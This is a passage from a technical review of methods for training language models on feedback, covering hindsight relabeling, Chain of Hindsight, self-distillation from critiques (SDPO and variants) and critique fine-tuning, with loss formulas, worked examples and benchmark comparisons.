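Finally, a new goal can be true of the attempt and demanding, but unlike anything a user would ask. "Multiply the number of pens by the price of a pack" exactly describes the attempt, but training on it would mostly improve answers to a request users don't make, and might strengthen the habit that caused the error.

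### Keeping the question and labelling the answer

The alternative is to leave the task unchanged and state how good the attempt is. Despite its name, Hindsight Instruction Relabeling does this in practice. Zhang and colleagues describe a general method for rewriting instructions, but in their experiments the script only switches between "Generate a correct answer to this problem" and "Generate a wrong answer to this problem". The model would still read that three pens cost 2 pounds, and would learn to answer 24 when asked for a wrong answer.

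The obvious danger is that the model ignores the instruction and learns to reply 24 regardless. Zhang and colleagues add a contrastive loss to prevent this. For output oᵢ, with question qᵢ and instruction pᵢ, it is

−log [ P(oᵢ | qᵢ, pᵢ) / Σₖ P(oᵢ | qₖ, pₖ) ]

where the sum runs over all the question-and-instruction pairs in the batch. Suppose there are two pairs, and the model gives the output a probability of 0.6 after its own pair and 0.2 after the other. The loss is then −log 0.75, or 0.29. If the model gives the output the same probability after both, the loss rises to 0.69.

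Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 12 reasoning tasks with FLAN-T5-large, a fairly small model, which generated its own training answers. The model's average score was about 68 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for a version trained only on the correct answers. Most of the advantage came from two tasks that involve tracking five or seven objects as people swap them. Ten of the tasks were multiple choice, where ruling out one option narrows down the rest, so wrong answers may be less informative on other kinds of task. They also didn't test the method without the contrastive loss, so how much the loss contributed is unknown.

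*Chain of Hindsight* puts a bad answer and a good one into the same sequence, such as "Bad: 12 x 2 = 24. Good: 4 x 2 = 8", so the model can compare them. Liu and colleagues use templates to turn people's ratings into feedback, and some templates put the good answer first. Their formula puts the loss on both answers, which always trains the model to produce the bad one too. Elsewhere they describe averaging the loss over only the last answer, in which case a bad answer that comes first would serve only as context.

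The two answers are often similar, so the model could do well in training by copying the first one. To discourage this, Liu and colleagues randomly hide up to 5 per cent of the earlier tokens. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) found that six small models without such training also tended to copy. They became more likely to repeat a failed action after seeing it in the transcript with its error message. Replacing the action with a description of the failure removed 76 per cent of the effect.

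In use, the model receives the question and the word "Good", with no bad answer to improve on. Human evaluators preferred its summaries to those of a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback by 45.3 to 30.8 per cent, with the rest ties. They also preferred them to those of a model trained on good and bad answers separately, each with its label, by 42.3 to 29.6 per cent. Smaller models trained this way did slightly worse than those given ordinary fine-tuning on good answers. More detailed wording in the feedback made little difference. Evaluators rated models trained with and without it as tied in 74.3 per cent of comparisons.

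In *Learning From Failure*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) labelled agents' successful and failed attempts differently. They had GPT-3.5 solve school mathematics problems with a calculator, then added a sentence to each problem asking for a correct or incorrect solution, depending on whether the attempt had succeeded. In one failed run, the problem asked for the pay for 50 minutes of babysitting at 12 dollars an hour. The agent multiplied 50 by 60 by 12 and reported 36,000. Llama-2-7B learned to reproduce this run when asked for an incorrect solution, and at test time it was asked only for correct ones.

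Trained on 2,000 successes, the model averaged 55.9 per cent on four sets of problems. Adding 10,000 unlabelled failures raised this to 63.4 per cent, and labelling them raised it to 64.6. Most of the improvement therefore came from the failures themselves, and training on unlabelled wrong reasoning is discussed later. Labels helped more when there were more successes. A larger 13-billion-parameter model scored 70.8 per cent when trained on 5,000 successes alone, 69.1 with unlabelled failures added and 71.3 with labelled ones.

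In a later comparison with fewer resources, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *NAT* that training with separate labels averaged 55.9 per cent, compared with 51.0 for training on successes alone and 50.1 for Chain of Hindsight. Chain of Hindsight needs both a right and a wrong answer to the same question, but GPT-3.5 often produced only right or only wrong answers.

### Does the label stay in control?

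All these labelling methods teach the model to produce bad answers under some condition. A little probability theory shows what they rely on. For a question x and an answer y,

p(y | x, good) = p(y | x) · p(good | x, y) / p(good | x)

The "good" label changes the model's answers only as far as the model can tell good answers from bad ones, an ability represented by the factor p(good | x, y). Suppose the training data has three answers of 24 for every correct answer of 8. A model that ignores the label will answer 24 three times in four, and one that distinguishes the two perfectly will always answer 8. On an unfamiliar problem where the model can't tell which answer is right, the label won't change its answers.

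This control can be incomplete, as the agents' tool calls show. Wang and colleagues measured how often each model called its calculator incorrectly. The rate was 3.58 per cent after training on successes alone, 10.47 per cent with unlabelled failures, and 7.90 per cent with labelled failures. The label therefore prevented only a little over a third of the additional errors, even though the model was always asked for a correct solution. Accuracy still rose, which Wang and colleagues attribute to better reasoning between calls.

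The meaning of the label hardly matters. Two random strings worked as well as "correct" and "incorrect" (64.0 and 63.6 per cent), and swapping the two words, so that successes were labelled "incorrect", gave 63.3 per cent. The label apparently serves only as an arbitrary marker for one of two groups, so this kind of written feedback is no more informative than a right-or-wrong score.

Labels also can't make up for poor data. When Wang and colleagues kept the 2,000 successes but replaced GPT-3.5's failures with 10,000 from a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, the average score fell to 52.7 per cent, below the 55.9 per cent from training on the successes alone. The new failures came from a model much closer to the one being trained, which is usually an advantage, but they presumably contained less reasoning worth imitating.

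*Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (2024) reports a more discouraging result. People taught a model to write robot code by chatting with it, and training on both successful and failed chats worked worse than training on the successful ones alone. One suggested reason is that the model predicted the outcome only at the end of each chat, so it could mix features of successful and failed chats as it wrote. But putting a success or failure label in the model's context didn't help either.

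A single label for a long run is also crude, because it treats every action in a failed run as bad, as Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025) object in *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*. In a simulated online shop, a failed GPT-4 run might still sensibly turn to the next page when everything on the first is too expensive. Lan and colleagues restart their own agent from several points along such a run. If it succeeds from a later point, they treat the steps leading there as useful and train on them. If it succeeds from one point but fails from the next, they infer that a harmful action came between them, and look for a successful run from the later point to teach recovery. Their agent completed 62 per cent of the shopping tasks, compared with 53.6 per cent for repeated training on successful runs alone. The method needs an environment that can return to any earlier state, which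 is easy to arrange in a simulated shop but not in a real one.

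## Can a model learn to answer as if it had already read the criticism?

Models can often repair a wrong answer after reading a comment on it, but users would prefer the right answer the first time. ILF works towards this by training the model on the whole repaired answer. Self-distillation from feedback needs no repaired answer, because it uses the comment to adjust individual tokens of the attempt.

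### One model in two roles

Researchers call the model the student when it sees only the task x, and the teacher when it also sees the feedback f. The teacher writes nothing. It only gives probabilities to the possible next tokens at each position of the student's attempt, and the loss adds up the divergence between the two sets of predictions:

loss = Σ_t KL( π(· | x, y0 up to t), π(· | x, f, y0 up to t) )

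Hübotter and colleagues hold the teacher's side fixed during each update, because otherwise the model could also reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

Take the start of the pen answer, and treat "12 x" and "4 x" as single tokens. The student gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2. The teacher, with the comment about packs of three in its context, gives them 0.1 and 0.8. The log ratios of teacher to student are

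log(0.1 / 0.7) = −1.95 and log(0.8 / 0.2) = +1.39

so training makes "12 x" less likely and "4 x" more likely, even though the student never wrote "4 x". Further along, after "12 x 2 =", both versions would probably predict "24", because that is what 12 times 2 makes. The log ratio there is close to zero, and training leaves the multiplication alone.

These log ratios replace the score used in reinforcement learning. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the group-average method described earlier, gives every token of an answer the same weight and provides no learning signal if all the attempts fail. The log ratios vary from token to token and don't require any attempt to succeed. Computing them also takes much less time than generating a new answer, because the teacher only has to process existing text. But a log ratio only measures how far the feedback shifts the model's predictions,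 and the loss includes no test of whether the shift is an improvement.

### Programs and science questions

Hübotter and colleagues call their version Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on 131 contest problems from the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. The feedback was like that of a coding website. For example, it could give the error (a division by zero), the line where it happened and the input that caused it. SDPO raised accuracy from 27.9 to 48.8 per cent, compared with 41.2 per cent for GRPO. It reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. Training and evaluation appear to use the same problems, with half of each problem's tests held back during training.

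They also tried something close to ILF, fine-tuning the student on correct answers that the teacher had written. This reached only 42.7 per cent and did slightly more damage to the model's other abilities.

When a problem had a correct solution among the model's other tries, Hübotter and colleagues put that solution in the teacher's context too. After 60 training steps, the model reached 39.9 per cent with error messages alone, 42.6 with its own correct solutions alone, and 48.3 with both. Adding the failed attempt to the teacher's context lowered the result to 44.5 per cent, because it biased the teacher towards that attempt. Error messages alone did about as well as GRPO's scores, although these runs stopped earlier.

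On science questions and tool use, where the only outside signal was whether an attempt was right or wrong, SDPO used the model's successful attempts as feedback on its failed ones. SDPO averaged 70.2 per cent and GRPO 66.6 per cent, though GRPO did better in biology.

SDPO's lead over GRPO varies between studies. Hübotter and colleagues found a gap of 7.6 points in the programming experiment. Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the same model in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* and found a gap of 1.7 points, with SDPO at 47.3 per cent and GRPO at 45.6.

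### Training on the second attempt

In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the teacher does write. The model makes an attempt, reads a critique and tries again. Training then makes a good second attempt more likely when the model sees only the task. Song and colleagues also call this self-distillation, but it is closer to ILF. It differs from ILF mainly in that training also makes bad second attempts less likely, and that the model being trained writes all the text.

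Song and colleagues found that the simpler alternative, rewarding both attempts with ordinary reinforcement learning, mostly teaches the model to revise. On Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, this method reached a first-attempt accuracy of 35.2 per cent, compared with 37.3 per cent for GRPO without critiques.

Their update multiplies the gradient of log π(y1 | x) by the second attempt's score minus a baseline. The usual baseline is the average score of the group's second attempts. But if all N of them succeed, or all fail, the difference is zero for every one, which happens with probability

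p^N + (1 − p)^N

where p is the chance that a second attempt succeeds. With eight attempts and p = 0.95, about two thirds of the groups teach the model nothing. The better the critiques work, the less it learns from them. Song and colleagues therefore subtract the average score of the *first* attempts. If a quarter of those were right, each correct revision gets +0.75, and the signal fades only as the first attempts improve.

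The other choice is whether to use importance weights, which also appeared in the derivation of ILF. The second attempts come from a model that has read the critique, so an unbiased estimate would weight each one by π(y1 | x) / π(y1 | x, y0, f). This weight is a product over all the tokens, so if the ratio is 0.9 at each of 100 tokens, the weight is about 0.00003, and a few unusual texts dominate the update. Song and colleagues drop the weights and accept some bias. In their tests, versions that kept the weights were unstable even when their size was limited, and fine-tuning on only the correct revisions also did worse.

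The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on critiques from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The table shows first-attempt results as percentages, except for stories, which a judge model scored out of ten.

| Task | Untrained | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, both attempts | Training on the second attempt | Predicting the critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
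| Binary Matrix puzzles | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path puzzles | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| Stories (LitBench) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The gains are very large on puzzles and modest in mathematics. Song and colleagues' method did worse when they replaced the critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, so the critique's content mattered. Some of that content may be knowledge that the much larger critic had and the student lacked. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) identifies a drawback of training on the second attempt, since the feedback describes a different text from the one the student learns from.

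The right-hand column shows their alternative, which adds a loss for predicting the critique, −log π(f | x, y0), to ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts. The added loss uses the attempt y0 only as context. This applies Weston's idea of predicting the teacher's reply to a model that writes its own answers. Song and colleagues argue that it helps most when success is rare. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the model needs on the order of a thousand attempts to estimate even one component of the gradient from scores, whereas every failure comes with a critique. Their proof assumes a simplified model and a fixed collection of attempts. After training, the model can also criticise its own answers, although the benefit levels off after a few rounds.

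Predicting feedback doesn't seem to be enough by itself. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) combined it with self-distillation for agents and found that each improved the other. Without self-distillation, the agents did worse on both benchmarks than they had before training.

### What should the teacher read?

*The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) reports that a student model solved more mathematics problems when its teacher was shown a "step-aligned critique" than when the teacher was shown a reference solution. The critic, a 32-billion-parameter model, received both the student's attempt and the reference solution. It copied the correct steps word for word, replaced the first wrong step and then finished the solution in the student's style. After training with these critiques, the student, Qwen3-1.7B, solved problems in 35.83 per cent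 of its tries, compared with 30.56 per cent when the teacher was shown the reference solution and 19.72 per cent with GRPO.

The log ratios suggest why. A reference solution usually uses a different method and notation from the student's answer, so a teacher that has read the solution gives lower probability to nearly every token of that answer, even when the answer is right. Much of the training then changes the student's wording. When the teacher read the step-aligned critique instead, the log ratios were positive on the correct steps and sharply negative just after the error.

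The result depended on what the critic copied. When it said a step was correct without repeating it, the log ratios on that step turned negative. When it quoted a wrong step and then corrected it, the log ratios on that step turned positive, so training would have reinforced the error. Kara and Ersoy suspect the cause is induction heads, parts of a network that continue a repeated passage the way it went before. If so, feedback that begins "You wrote 12 x 2 = 24" could make "12 x" more likely. Their evidence consists of plots for individual answers, but it fits what happened when Hübotter and colleagues showed the teacher the failed attempt. It also fits Gumaan's finding that models repeat failed actions they can see in the transcript.

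Kara and Ersoy tested on only 30 problems and used the same 30 to pick each method's best checkpoint. A lead of 5.27 points is about one and a half problems. The critiques also contain a complete corrected solution, including the final answer, so the result is at least as much about corrections as about criticism. It resembles the earlier finding that small repairs to CodeGen's own programs made better training data than the benchmark's solutions.

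Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, tested criticism more directly. They had other models mark the faulty sentences in wrong answers, then measured how much a given context shifted the teacher's predictions just after the first fault. They expressed this shift in standard deviations of the shifts after sound sentences in the same answer. For Qwen3-1.7B, a reference solution produced almost no shift, between −0.17 and +0.14 on three sets of problems. A critique by GPT-5.2 produced a shift of between +0.75 and +0.99, although GPT-5.2 had read the same reference solution.

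Their explanation is that finding an error requires a search, comparing the attempt with the solution until the two disagree. A critic writes out this comparison, while a teacher that only assigns probabilities to existing text does not. But GPT-5.2 is also a far stronger model. When Qwen3-1.7B wrote the critiques itself, the shift was only +0.16 to +0.25, so the explanation accounts for at most part of the difference.

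Each critique quoted the faulty sentence and gave a reason it was wrong. Maniparambil and colleagues found that the quotation mainly determined where the predictions changed, and the reason determined how they changed. On logic puzzles with a larger teacher, a quotation without a reason made the student's faulty continuation more likely, as Kara and Ersoy's account would predict.

Giving the teacher too much information can also harm the student. A teacher that has seen the answer seldom uses words like "wait" and "maybe", and the student learns to drop them. Hübotter and colleagues count this as a benefit. On one chemistry question, a model trained with GRPO wrote 5,549 tokens, including "Wait" 25 times, and got the answer wrong, while the SDPO model got it right in 764 tokens. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026)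 reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for mathematics, where performance fell by up to 40 per cent. The paper finds that a richly informed teacher suppresses expressions of uncertainty, which speeds up learning on a narrow range of problems but hurts performance on unfamiliar ones, where the model needs to recognise that it may be wrong. The two findings are compatible if the chemistry test questions were much like the training questions.

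In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Robert and Qader (2026) review this problem, which they call collapse, a narrowing of the solutions a model can produce. In one experiment they cite, self-distillation raised the share of problems solved in one try from 71.9 to 73.4 per cent but lowered the share solved at least once in 16 tries from 83.6 to 78.5 per cent. They consider error feedback one of the safer things to show a teacher because it reveals less of the solution, but they admit the evidence for their ranking is incomplete.

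### When the model can't use the feedback

If a comment doesn't change the model's predictions, there is nothing to distil. This is nearly the case for small models. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO's lead over GRPO shrank with smaller Qwen3 models, and that SDPO did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Mixing the SDPO and GRPO signals helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the 8-billion-parameter one.

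Li, Nijkamp and colleagues report that SDPO does even worse with base models, driving their accuracy to nearly zero. They suspect that a model that follows instructions poorly can't make sense of a prompt containing feedback. The feedback then changes its predictions without improving them, and the student copies them.

Their remedy, variational policy distillation, trains the teacher as well. It adds up the log ratios over a whole attempt and treats the total as the teacher's verdict:

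r = β Σ_t log [ teacher's probability of token t / student's probability of token t ]

The teacher update raises r for attempts that a checker found correct and lowers it for wrong ones, with each attempt's own feedback in the context. This trains the model to use feedback. The student update is ordinary self-distillation. The teacher and student share one set of parameters, and five student updates for each teacher update worked best.

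On science questions, this brought Qwen3-1.7B to 74.3 per cent, compared with 69.8 for GRPO and 66.3 for SDPO. The larger Qwen3-8B gained less over SDPO (77.2 against 74.4), perhaps because it could already read feedback fairly well. Training took 30 to 55 per cent longer. In mathematics and with base models, the method only delayed the collapse, and GRPO remained the better choice.

### When the feedback is wrong

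*Fisher-Informed Recalibration for Feedback-Based On-Policy Self-Distillation of LLMs* (2026) objects that the standard loss treats all feedback as infallible, although a misleading comment changes the teacher's predictions just as a good one does. The problem matters most when the critic is weaker than the model it criticises, as human critics may increasingly be.

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a weak critic can still help, since pointing out a missing condition is easier than solving the problem. Before self-distillation, they keep a critique only if the strong model's revision using it is correct and the critique itself is relevant and useful as guidance. They check the critique separately because a strong model may repair its answer despite a useless comment.

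With a 3.8-billion-parameter critic, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 improved from 61.6 to 68.7 per cent on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. On 121 difficult science questions, a smaller pair of models rose from 38.2 to a peak of 42.7 per cent, then fell to 39.3 by the end of training. Jin and colleagues don't compare this with training on the correctness check alone. That check also requires known answers, which are missing in the cases where people would have to rely on weak critics.

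They had good reason to filter the critiques, because the worst ones cancelled the whole gain from revising. Without any training, Phi-4 solved 83.8 per cent of a set of graduate-level science questions at least once in 16 tries. The figure rose to 90.4 per cent when it revised each answer using the weak critic's comments, but was only 83.3 per cent when they reused critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one.

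Another safeguard is to learn only from the results of the feedback. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) has the model refine its answers using critiques, then applies reinforcement learning to the attempts and refinements together. For one 7-billion-parameter model, step-by-step critiques led to successful refinements in about 36 per cent of cases. When the model was told only that its answer was wrong, the rate was 2 per cent, and adding the correct final answer didn't help.

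*MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) is stricter, using feedback only when all eight attempts at a problem have failed, a case in which the model learns nothing from GRPO. The model then tries again with the feedback in its context, for up to two more rounds. If only some of the new attempts succeed, GRPO compares them with the new failures. If all succeed, a separate loss favours them over the previous round's failures. If none succeed, the model isn't updated, so useless feedback wastes only computing time.

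The team trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with several methods and four sources of feedback, then averaged its accuracy over eight benchmarks. GRPO, which uses no feedback, scored 61.2 per cent.

| Source of feedback | SDPO | Predicting the critique | Critique-GRPO | MulFeRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 57.9 | 58.4 | 58.2 | 61.3 |
| The untrained model itself | 60.1 | 59.7 | 61.4 | 65.6 |
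| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8 | 62.4 | 62.1 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 61.5 | 62.8 | 63.7 | 68.4 |

With feedback from the weakest source, MulFeRL matched GRPO and the three older methods all did worse. Even with GPT-4o's feedback, SDPO beat GRPO by only 0.3 points. MulFeRL's developers ran all these comparisons, and their method takes more computation than the others, so its lead may be somewhat overstated. Those facts less easily explain why the other methods did worse as the feedback got worse.

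A checker of final answers can't catch every fault in feedback, and many tasks have no such checker. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) gives an example from image generation. Whenever an image missed something in the request, a critic rewrote the request more explicitly, and the teacher saw the rewritten version. In 59 to 74 per cent of its revisions, the critic also added a setting or lighting that wasn't in the request. After five rounds of training, the share of images with a sunset had risen from 2.2 per cent to over 80 per cent, while the images matched the requests hardly any better.

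## Does learning to criticise answers make a model better at producing them?

Most of the methods described so far use a critique to write or adjust an answer. Critique fine-tuning (CFT) instead trains the model only to write the critique, given a question and a possibly wrong answer. The model is then tested on answering new questions directly, which CFT doesn't train it to do. Wang, Yue and Chen nevertheless found that CFT raised mathematics scores more than training on good answers did.

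### The same answers as targets and as context

Wang, Yue and Chen took their questions and answers from WebInstruct, a collection that language models had extracted from educational and quiz websites. About two thirds of it is mathematics, and nobody had checked the answers. GPT-4o wrote a short critique of each of 50,000 answers, ending with a verdict on whether it was right. One answer listed the production of eggs and sperm among the functions of mitosis, and the critique pointed out that they come from meiosis instead. GPT-4o judged about 56 per cent of the answers correct, although Wang, Yue and Chen elsewhere put the error rate above half.

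The baselines for CFT were three kinds of SFT, also trained on 50,000 examples each. One used the raw WebInstruct answers as targets, one used only answers that GPT-4o had judged correct, and one used answers that GPT-4o wrote. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, ranging from school word problems to competition questions.

| What the model learned to write | DeepSeek-Math-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) |
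|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 20.3 | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| Raw answers | 16.1 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| Verified answers | 21.8 | 38.2 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o's answers | 24.0 | 36.8 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o's critiques of the raw answers (CFT) | 27.5 | 48.6 | 57.1 |

CFT and the first kind of SFT used the same unreliable answers. Qwen2.5-7B lost 17 points when it learned to write those answers, but gained 11 when it only read them and learned to write the critiques. The errors evidently did far less harm as context than as targets. But the targets in the two runs also came from different models, and GPT-4o was much better than those that had compiled WebInstruct. SFT on GPT-4o's own answers is the fairer comparison, and CFT beat it by 3.5 to 11.8 points.

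CFT also needed only an hour of training on eight processors. On five benchmarks, the resulting model scored within a point of the one from SimpleRL, a reinforcement learning project that used about 140 times as much computing.

### What the critiques need to be like

Wang, Yue and Chen varied the training data for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had reached 57.1 per cent. Training on critiques of the model's own answers gave a slightly lower score, 55.1. Training on a model's own text has usually helped in this field, but here the answers are only context, so their source may matter less. With a weaker critic, GPT-4o-mini, the score fell to 52.0, still above all three kinds of SFT. A version with shorter critiques scored 55.2, which suggests that the gain does not come mainly from the extra text that critiques tend to contain compared with answers.

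The critiques didn't have to be very accurate either. Wang, Yue and Chen read 50 of GPT-4o's critiques and found mistakes in about 20 per cent, such as rejecting a sound answer or missing an error in the algebra.

CFT scored higher on WebInstruct than on NuminaMath, a collection of mathematics problems with cleaner solutions. On NuminaMath, SFT reached 47.3 per cent and CFT 53.2. On WebInstruct, SFT on the raw answers reached 35.1 and CFT 57.1. WebInstruct also covers more topics, so the errors in its answers may not be the reason for its higher CFT score. Adding 50,000 good solutions to the critiques lowered that score to 54.8, and training on those solutions after CFT lowered it to 51.6.

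### Six hundred critiques of one problem

In *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Nie and colleagues (2025) reduced the training questions to one, about the pressure of wind on a sail. Ten models each wrote ten solutions, and seven commercial models criticised every solution. After filtering and trimming, 600 critiques remained.

On a slightly different set of six benchmarks, training on these critiques raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 27.3 to 42.2 per cent. Reinforcement learning on the same single problem reached 40.2 but used more than 20 times as much compute. Training on 600 correct solutions to the problem lowered the score to 22.9, and SFT on about 41,000 different problems raised it only to 28.9.

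A single exercise about wind can't teach a model the mathematics it needs for olympiad questions, so most of this gain must come from abilities the model already had. Wang, Nie and colleagues share this view. They also cite research in which random rewards raised the scores of Qwen2.5-Math models, but not those of other model families. Gains on Qwen are therefore weaker evidence that a training method works. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved too, but only from 17.5 to 21.7 per cent.

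Variety among the solutions helped. When all 100 came from one model, the score fell to 37.6 or 38.7 per cent, depending on the model. The problem that gave the best score was one that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved about half the time. Critiques of two easier problems and a harder one gave scores between 36.3 and 38.7 per cent, perhaps because a model that nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails produces less varied solutions.

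Filtering didn't necessarily remove every bad critique. In the training example that Wang, Nie and colleagues print, the solution gives the cube root of 2,048 as 12, when it is about 12.7. The critic approves this after claiming to verify that 1,728 x 4 / 256 is 32, but the correct value is 27.

### The critic's knowledge

A critique from a stronger model often contains correct reasoning, and sometimes a full solution. In the one-problem study, the instructions told critics to supply a full solution whenever the answer was wrong. CFT could therefore be ordinary imitation of a good teacher. The comparison with GPT-4o's own answers counts against this, because the same teacher wrote both sets of targets. But the drop with GPT-4o-mini suggests that some of the benefit depends on the teacher.

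In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had models criticise their own solutions, without a teacher. These models already reasoned at length before answering. The researchers used known answers to discard wrong critiques, then compared training on the rest with training on an equal number of the model's own correct solutions. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 58.5 per cent on four benchmarks before training, 59.1 after training on solutions and 61.7 after training on critiques. The 14-billion-parameter model averaged 68.1, 68.6 and 69.8, and the smallest models hardly changed. The researchers also compared critiques and answers written by the same teacher, DeepSeek-R1. On the AIME 2024 competition, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 60.2 per cent after training on the teacher's critiques and 59.2 after training on its answers. Training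 on critiques keeps an advantage in these controlled comparisons, but it's much smaller than in the original experiment.

The training doesn't even need written critiques as targets. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model solved problems and then judged whether each solution was right. Reinforcement learning rewarded only correct verdicts. Each batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so the model couldn't do well by always giving the same verdict. On six mathematics benchmarks, models trained this way solved about as many problems as models rewarded for solving them.

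| Model | Rewarded for solving (%) | Rewarded for judging (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 20.2 | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 28.5 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.9 | 38.4 |

The largest model trained to judge also used about a quarter as many tokens per problem as its counterpart. Training models to solve problems improved their judging less reliably. It lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy in judging another model's solutions from 59.8 to 55.2 per cent, though the largest model improved.

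*LLaVA-Critic-R1* (2025) reports a similar transfer in a model that handles images. The training data originally included explanations by GPT, but the researchers discarded them and rewarded the model only for picking the better of two responses. The model improved at answering as well as judging.

These results fit Weston's explanation of his early dialogue experiments, that a learner has to work out the right answer in order to predict whether the teacher will approve. A model that reasons before giving its verdict will often solve at least part of the problem, and the reward reinforces that reasoning. This would also explain why the content of individual critiques matters less than one might expect.

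### Criticising actions

*Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares training agents on critiques and on corrections of the same mistakes. The researchers recorded agents serving airline and retail customers and shopping in a simulated online store. Gemma 4 31B reviewed every action, using information the agents lacked, such as a list of the correct actions. For each wrong action, it wrote a critique and a better action. The agents then learned to produce either the critique or the better action, with the mistake left in the context. In both versions, the agents also trained on their own correct actions, at a tenth of the usual weight.

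Learning the critique worked better than learning the better action in all eight combinations of model and task, by 5.0 points on average. Much of that average comes from one small model in the online store, which completed 54.8 per cent of tasks after learning critiques and 37.1 per cent after learning better actions. The average lead in the other seven cases was about 3 points. In the two cases where Gemma 4 31B reviewed its own actions, the lead was 2.4 and 2.5 points. Learning both usually worked best.

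Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, trained a coding agent on its own explanations, without a teacher. Qwen3.5-4B attempted a programming task, looked at the available feedback and explained which decision had mattered and why. Training raised the probability of that explanation only. After 20 updates, the agent solved 49.2 per cent of the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 44.2 per cent before training and 48.0 per cent after 40 updates of GRPO. It solved six more problems than the agent trained with GRPO.

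Light and colleagues also measured how training on explanations changed the probability of individual steps in the agent's old attempts. It made 32 per cent of correct steps more likely, compared with 21 per cent of incorrect ones. With GRPO, the figures were 44 and 45 per cent. The explanations thus affected correct and incorrect steps differently, although the steps themselves were never training targets. When Light and colleagues asked for explanations of how the agent could have solved the task more directly, its later attempts became about 12 per cent shorter.

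### How much of the lead is real?

Part of CFT's lead over SFT comes from the damage SFT did. Qwen2.5-7B had already learned a lot of mathematics in pretraining, and imitating GPT-4o's answers lowered its accuracy on school word problems from 85.4 to 77.4 per cent. Zeng and colleagues saw something similar when small agents imitated Gemma 4 31B's complete runs. In the online store their success rates fell from between 24 and 43 per cent to between 15 and 19, because they kept searching until they ran out of turns. (With airline and retail customers, however, imitation did better than critiques for two of the three models.)

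Comparing CFT with the untrained model controls for such damage, and in the original study CFT scored 7 to 19 points higher. But the untrained model's score is itself uncertain. On the benchmarks of the one-problem study, Wang, Nie and colleagues measured 27.3 per cent for the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while other researchers who evaluated it more carefully obtained 32.2. With the higher figure, the gain from CFT falls from 14.9 to 10.0 points.

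Another flaw is that Wang, Yue and Chen reported whichever checkpoint, or saved version, of each model did best on MATH-500, a set of problems from MATH, one of the six test benchmarks. This probably inflated the MATH scores, but the SFT checkpoints were chosen the same way, and CFT's biggest lead for Qwen2.5-Math-7B was on a different benchmark. Wang, Nie and colleagues chose their checkpoints using 500 other MATH problems and still found a large gain.

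### Models that CFT doesn't help

Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, tested the published CFT version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five benchmarks and measured a score of 48.9 per cent, close to the 50.2 originally reported. Their test supports the original measurement but does not address how the checkpoint was chosen.

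They had less success with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions. GPT-4o's critiques raised its mathematics average from 41.3 to 43.5 per cent, while imitating answers from a larger Llama model raised it to 43.7. CFT did better on science and general reasoning, but the model's score on IFEval, the test of following precise instructions, fell from 76.9 to 55.6 per cent. Training a model only to write critiques may well make it worse at writing other things. Wang, Yue and Chen had found a small improvement on IFEval, but their model started at around 27 per cent, so its score had little room to fall.

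Kapusuzoglu and colleagues also found CFT sensitive to the learning rate. When they used a rate five times higher, the same as Wang, Yue and Chen's, the average fell from 39.3 to 30.1 per cent. These comparisons come from the developers of a rival method, which trains on the corrected answer and keeps the critique as context.

Training on critiques can lower the accuracy of models that already reason at length. When Wang, Song and colleagues trained one such model on the original WebInstruct critiques, its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 55.6 to 44.8 per cent. They attribute the drop to the critiques' short reasoning, and the same model improved when it trained on long critiques. Wang, Nie and colleagues also report mixed results with strong reasoning models. CFT's large gains therefore occur mainly in base models.

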